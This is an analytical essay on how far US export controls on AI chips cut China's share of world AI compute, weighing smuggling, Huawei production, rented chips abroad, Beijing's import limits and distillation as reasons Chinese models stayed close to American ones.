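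The new rule is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai's delay up to that point, because it gave existing providers 90 days to obtain licences. One source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027. Moonshot's longer interval is a worst-case forecast, and a source said that defences against distillation had slowed its work too. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. A developer slowed by such defences would probably rather blame a chip shortage than admit relying on a rival's answers.

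Moonshot is more vulnerable than Tencent because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign providers. According to one of the sources, capacity available in China could not replace them. Moonshot has been looking for computing to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If Tencent loses access abroad, it can still train on older chips it owns.

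Companies that build products on existing models have barely noticed the change. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology company, told AFP that few of them train their own models and that those that do don't need very powerful chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* also quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor who described developers as worried but not yet depressed. Chen's online essay about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down. If other pessimistic accounts have also disappeared, the public record makes the shortage look milder than it is.

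## How long the controls took to work, and whether they were the cause

American chips that China had bought legally made up about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2023 and about 5% by March 2025, 29 months after the first controls. The share from all AI chips inside China had hardly changed by the end of 2025, because smuggled and Chinese-made chips had replaced most of the missing imports. The controls were probably the main reason legal purchases collapsed. Their effect on China's total compute was smaller and is much less certain.

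### Where the time went

About half of the 29 months passed before the controls cut off much computing power, because Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that these sales would keep the policy from working as intended. Washington took another ten months to restrict the two chips, a delay that had nothing to do with how quickly chips go out of date.

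Sales dropped within months after Washington acted. By February 2024, China accounted for only a mid-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (Lim 2024, *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*). Revenue recovered as the H20 went on sale, but the chip added little rated speed.

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a country that receives no new chips loses half its share in under eight months. China was still buying H20s and AMD's MI308X, so halving took about six months longer:

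| Part of the delay | Months |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to the end of 2023, when the A800 and H800 kept China supplied for most of the time | 15 |
| Turnover of the stock, if no legal chips had arrived after 2023 | 8 |
| Extra time because H20s and MI308Xs kept arriving | 6 |

Stockpiled Nvidia chips made little lasting difference to China's share. If Chinese buyers had bought an extra quarter's worth of A800s and H800s (66,000 H100e) before the October 2023 ban, the share would have been 3 percentage points higher at the end of 2023, but only 0.3 points higher two years later.

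Stockpiled parts mattered more. Huawei had enough TSMC processors and South Korean memory to build nearly all the Ascend chips it sold through 2025, and those chips made up 3.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. The memory should last until about the end of 2026, two years after the United States restricted its sale.

Smuggling has propped up the share since 2024. The chip counts for the end of 2025, with Epoch AI's median for smuggling, show how little of China's compute still came from legal imports:

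| Chips inside China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Legal American chips bought before the October 2023 rules | 0.22 million | 1.1% |
| Legal American chips bought afterwards | 0.25 million | 1.2% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3.3% |
| Huawei chips | 0.70 million | 3.5% |
| Other Chinese-designed chips | 0.20 million | 1.0% |
| Total | 2.03 million | 10% |

China's total inflow in 2024 and 2025 was about 10% of the compute the world added, nearly the same as its share of the existing stock. With that inflow, the formula gives China a share of about 10% at the end of 2025, which matches the chip counts. If China had received only legal American chips after 2023, its share would have fallen from 11% to about 2.4% in two years. Old chips lost their importance as fast as the forecasters expected, but the forecasters wrongly assumed that new ones would stop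 arriving.

China's share of the world's new compute seems not to have fallen clearly until 2026. Huawei expects to make about 880,000 H100e this year, and its Chinese rivals may add 330,000. Smugglers may have brought in around 250,000, and H200 sales came to at most 210,000. Together these are 4 to 5% of the 33 million H100e the world is likely to add, which would bring China's share of all compute down to about 7% by the end of the year. Estimates this rough can barely detect a drop from 10% to 7%, and the drop would come more than four years after the first rules.

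The share of computing power that Chinese companies can use, including rented chips, may take longer to fall. Foreign data centres that already serve them have until February 2027 to get licences.

### American spending as a rival explanation

China's share could have fallen even without controls, because American companies were buying so many chips. Lim reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue in early 2024 was 265% higher than a year before. In 2025, China's leading internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent, according to a UBS estimate in Mint.

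The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022. If a tenth of the American spending had bought a tenth as many chips, China would have got about 7% of the world's new compute in 2025. McGuire estimates that American cloud companies spend seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, which would imply about 10%. China's legal imports were well under 1%, so a lack of money can't explain their collapse. But 7 to 10% is close to what China obtained in 2025 from all sources. If China would have spent the same without the controls, the controls mainly changed where it got its chips and what it paid for them.

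Chinese developers have less money than American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that capital, as well as compute, was among the constraints on Chinese AI. He added that Beijing cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about reaching human-level AI first. Those priorities would probably have limited demand for chips even without export controls.

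McGuire replies that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. Mint reports that the controls have discouraged many of them from pursuing the most advanced AI. If so, the controls are part of the reason spending is low.

Nvidia's accounts support McGuire. Chinese customers' share of its revenue barely changed in the year to January 2025, while its total revenue doubled. Their purchases kept pace with the American boom as long as they could buy H20s. Their share then more than halved in the year that the US restricted the H20. If money had been the main limit, most of that fall should have come a year earlier. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Nvidia's older way of counting shows a larger fall in the earlier year.

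Tencent's spending also suggests that companies had money but lacked chips to buy. Its quarterly capital spending rose fivefold within a year, probably in large part to buy Chinese chips. Goldman Sachs, in a projection McGuire cites, had expected capital spending by China's big cloud companies to stay largely flat through 2027.

### Countries the controls did not target

Japan, Germany and France also fell behind, although the controls weren't aimed at them. Epoch AI describes them as former leaders in high-performance computing that now play marginal roles in AI. In Pilz and colleagues' March 2025 data, the European Union had less than half as much AI compute as China and a seventeenth as much as the United States. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to American dominance in cloud computing and AI development. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the cloud market in 2019.

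So a country could lose share without export controls, but these countries are a poor guide to how much China would have lost anyway. Much of their earlier computing power was in public supercomputers, and the public sector's share of the dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. China had large internet companies that wanted the same chips as their American rivals and made up about a fifth of Nvidia's market.

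China's share of the world's compute, counting legal American chips and Huawei's, fell by about 40% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to ownership data from Epoch AI. As a comparison group, everyone other than China and the five largest American cloud companies saw their share fall by roughly 15%, from about 27% to 23%. If China's share would have fallen at the same rate without the controls, the boom at the five largest companies explains about a third of its loss. But the comparison group includes fast-growing American companies such as xAI, so the share held by buyers in other countries probably fell by more than 15%. In that case, the boom would explain more of China's loss.

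### If China had kept its share of Nvidia's sales

Shortly before the October 2023 rules, China was buying about 19% of the AI compute that Nvidia sold. Nvidia supplied roughly two-thirds of the 18 million H100e that the world added in 2024 and 2025. If China had kept that share, it would have bought about 2.2 million H100e in those two years, nine times what it legally bought.

| China's share of world stock, end of 2025 | American chips only | With Chinese-designed chips |
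|---|---|---|
| Actual, including smuggled chips | 6% | 10% |
| China keeps 19% of Nvidia's sales | 12% | 17% |
| China's share of Nvidia's sales keeps sliding | 9% | 14% |

With a constant 19%, China would have had 17% of the world's compute if its own chipmakers' sales were unchanged, and 12% if they had sold nothing. It actually had 10%, so on this estimate the controls reduced its share by 2 to 7 percentage points. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, the share was about 15%, which is between the 12% and 17% estimates. The controls may therefore have moved Chinese companies' computing abroad without reducing their share of the world's compute.

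The 19% figure is uncertain and comes from a single quarter, a year after the first controls. McGuire says Nvidia got 20 to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls. If China had still accounted for 25% of Nvidia's sales, American chips alone would have given it 16% of the world's stock.

Assuming a constant share may also overstate what China would have had without the controls. China's part of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% to 21.5% in the year to January 2023, and the controls were in force for less than four months of that year. The last row of the table assumes that this decline continued at the same rate. If Chinese chipmakers would also have sold very little without the controls, China would have ended up with about 9%, slightly less than it actually had. I doubt this, because the revenue figures include gaming cards as well as AI chips, but the total effect of the controls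 could have been close to zero.

The calculation also assumes that every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for buyers elsewhere. If Nvidia could have made extra chips for China, the world's stock would have been about 2 million H100e larger, which would lower the 12% to 11%.

A published counterfactual gives a much larger effect. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, from October 2025, estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports. Selling China the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip that Washington never approved, would cut that ratio to less than four. The estimate compares compute added in one year rather than total stocks, and it assumes no smuggling, although smuggling had supplied about a third of all the compute in China by the end of 2025. It therefore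 describes the possible effect of a strict ban, which China never faced.

### Beijing's own import limits

The Chinese government's own actions caused little of the fall in China's share before 2026. It reportedly discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after the US began licensing sales again in August 2025. Two quarters of H20 sales at the old rate would have added only about 80,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.4% of the world's stock.

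The H200 was a bigger loss. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that a new US rule could allow up to a million chips, and by the end of May the US government had approved 879,000. If all 879,000 had arrived, China's share at the end of 2026 would be about 8% instead of 7%. On these rough figures, Beijing's refusal of the chips accounts for over a third of the expected fall in China's share this year.

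Beijing refused the H20 to push companies towards domestic chips, according to the Hindustan Times, and this explanation is more convincing than McGuire's. McGuire considered the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win permission for better chips. President Trump's decision to allow the H200 fits that view, but Beijing then held back most of the H200s too.

That aim is older than the controls. A 2017 government plan had already named hardware as one of China's weak points in AI, according to Blablová and Rahman. But Beijing's reported limits on buying Nvidia chips came only after repeated American bans had shown how suddenly the supply could stop. I think Beijing's refusal was partly a delayed effect of the controls, though Beijing might have closed the market without them.

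### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in selling to China, argues that American policy has "already largely backfired" because it handed the company's Chinese customers to local rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* also cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, as domestic vendors came to cover up to 80% of demand. Kumar (2025), a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, also argues that the controls pushed China to build its own hardware. He thinks advanced chips only make AI cheaper, so China can succeed without them.

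Chinese customers changed their plans. Within a month of the October 2023 ban, Martin Lau said Tencent would look for Chinese chips to train its models. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Huawei's share of the Chinese market doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025. It also reports a UBS forecast that domestic chips could rise from 40% of the AI processors China buys in 2025 to almost 90% in 2028.

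Having customers also helps Huawei improve its product. Huawei has been sending engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to move software written for Nvidia's chips onto its own, according to Blablová and Rahman. The problems they fix for one customer should cause less trouble for the next. While those companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they had little reason to switch. This seems the best argument that the controls hastened substitution, and the improvements would build up over years.

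However, much of the progress began before the controls. Huawei released the Ascend 910A in 2019 and the 910B in 2022, so it had designed both before it could react to the ban on Nvidia's chips. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was also rising before the controls. Blablová and Rahman find that it grew about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13% for foreign chips.

Extra demand also can't raise output much while factories are the bottleneck. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and the companion controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much it can make. If domestic chips had 90% of the Chinese market in 2028, that could mean that Chinese chipmakers had grown enormously or that Chinese companies could buy few foreign chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market has been rising, but its share of the world's new compute will probably fall this year.

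Chinese companies had made AI chips equivalent to 900,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Even if the controls caused all of that production, it is less than half of the roughly 2 million H100e of additional legal imports that China would have received if it had kept 19% of Nvidia's sales. So far, any boost to domestic production has been too small to offset the direct effect of the controls. Domestic production could still offset it after 2028 if China solves its memory and manufacturing problems.

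### Why Chinese models stayed close

A country's share of compute is a poor guide to how good its best models are. According to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In January 2026, Mint reported that the gap had shrunk to as little as 4 months.

Others measure a smaller gap. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. A small lead in points can still take months to make up, so this doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate as much as it seems to. Epoch AI also estimates that the best openly available models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but that comparison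 leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones.

A gap in months also depends on how it is measured. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Comparing it with the older one gives a longer gap than comparing it with the newer one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's scores and measure the distance between the curves.

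ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. That is more than twice the ratio between the two countries' totals, probably in part because dozens of Chinese developers share a smaller supply. The Institute expects a 16-fold advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute, but the measured lead is about half that.

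It attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates recovers about six and a half months. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, six and a half months is worth 4 times the compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates a similar effect from experiments with distilled models. For example, Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat its best rivals of the same size with a sixth of the training text.

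The same essay argues that two other explanations are weaker. The first is that a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to invent better methods, but testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and American companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. The second is that Chinese developers can save research effort by copying published or leaked ideas, but American companies can copy Chinese ideas just as easily, especially when the models are open.

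Some analysts consider distillation less important. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the known campaigns against Anthropic's models had a very mixed impact and notes that much distillation is routine data cleaning. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts also credited more efficient engineering. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate of six and a half months largely on experiments with a single DeepSeek model, so it could be quite inaccurate.

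The simplest explanation for the stable gap in models is that the gap in compute may have been stable too. Epoch AI weakly favours this explanation, and it fits the chip counts, which show little change in China's share of the world's compute between 2023 and 2025. The quality of Chinese models in those years is therefore weak evidence of what a real cutoff would do.

The latest estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models are slightly worse for China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported, citing Epoch AI, that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimates, because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release.

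If the gap does widen, it will be hard to say how much the chip controls contributed, because Chinese developers may lose much of their access to both rented chips and distilled data in the same year. American companies tightened their defences against distillation only months before Washington restricted rented chips. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data harvested through distillation by 90 to 99%, though according to The Business Times, Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead.
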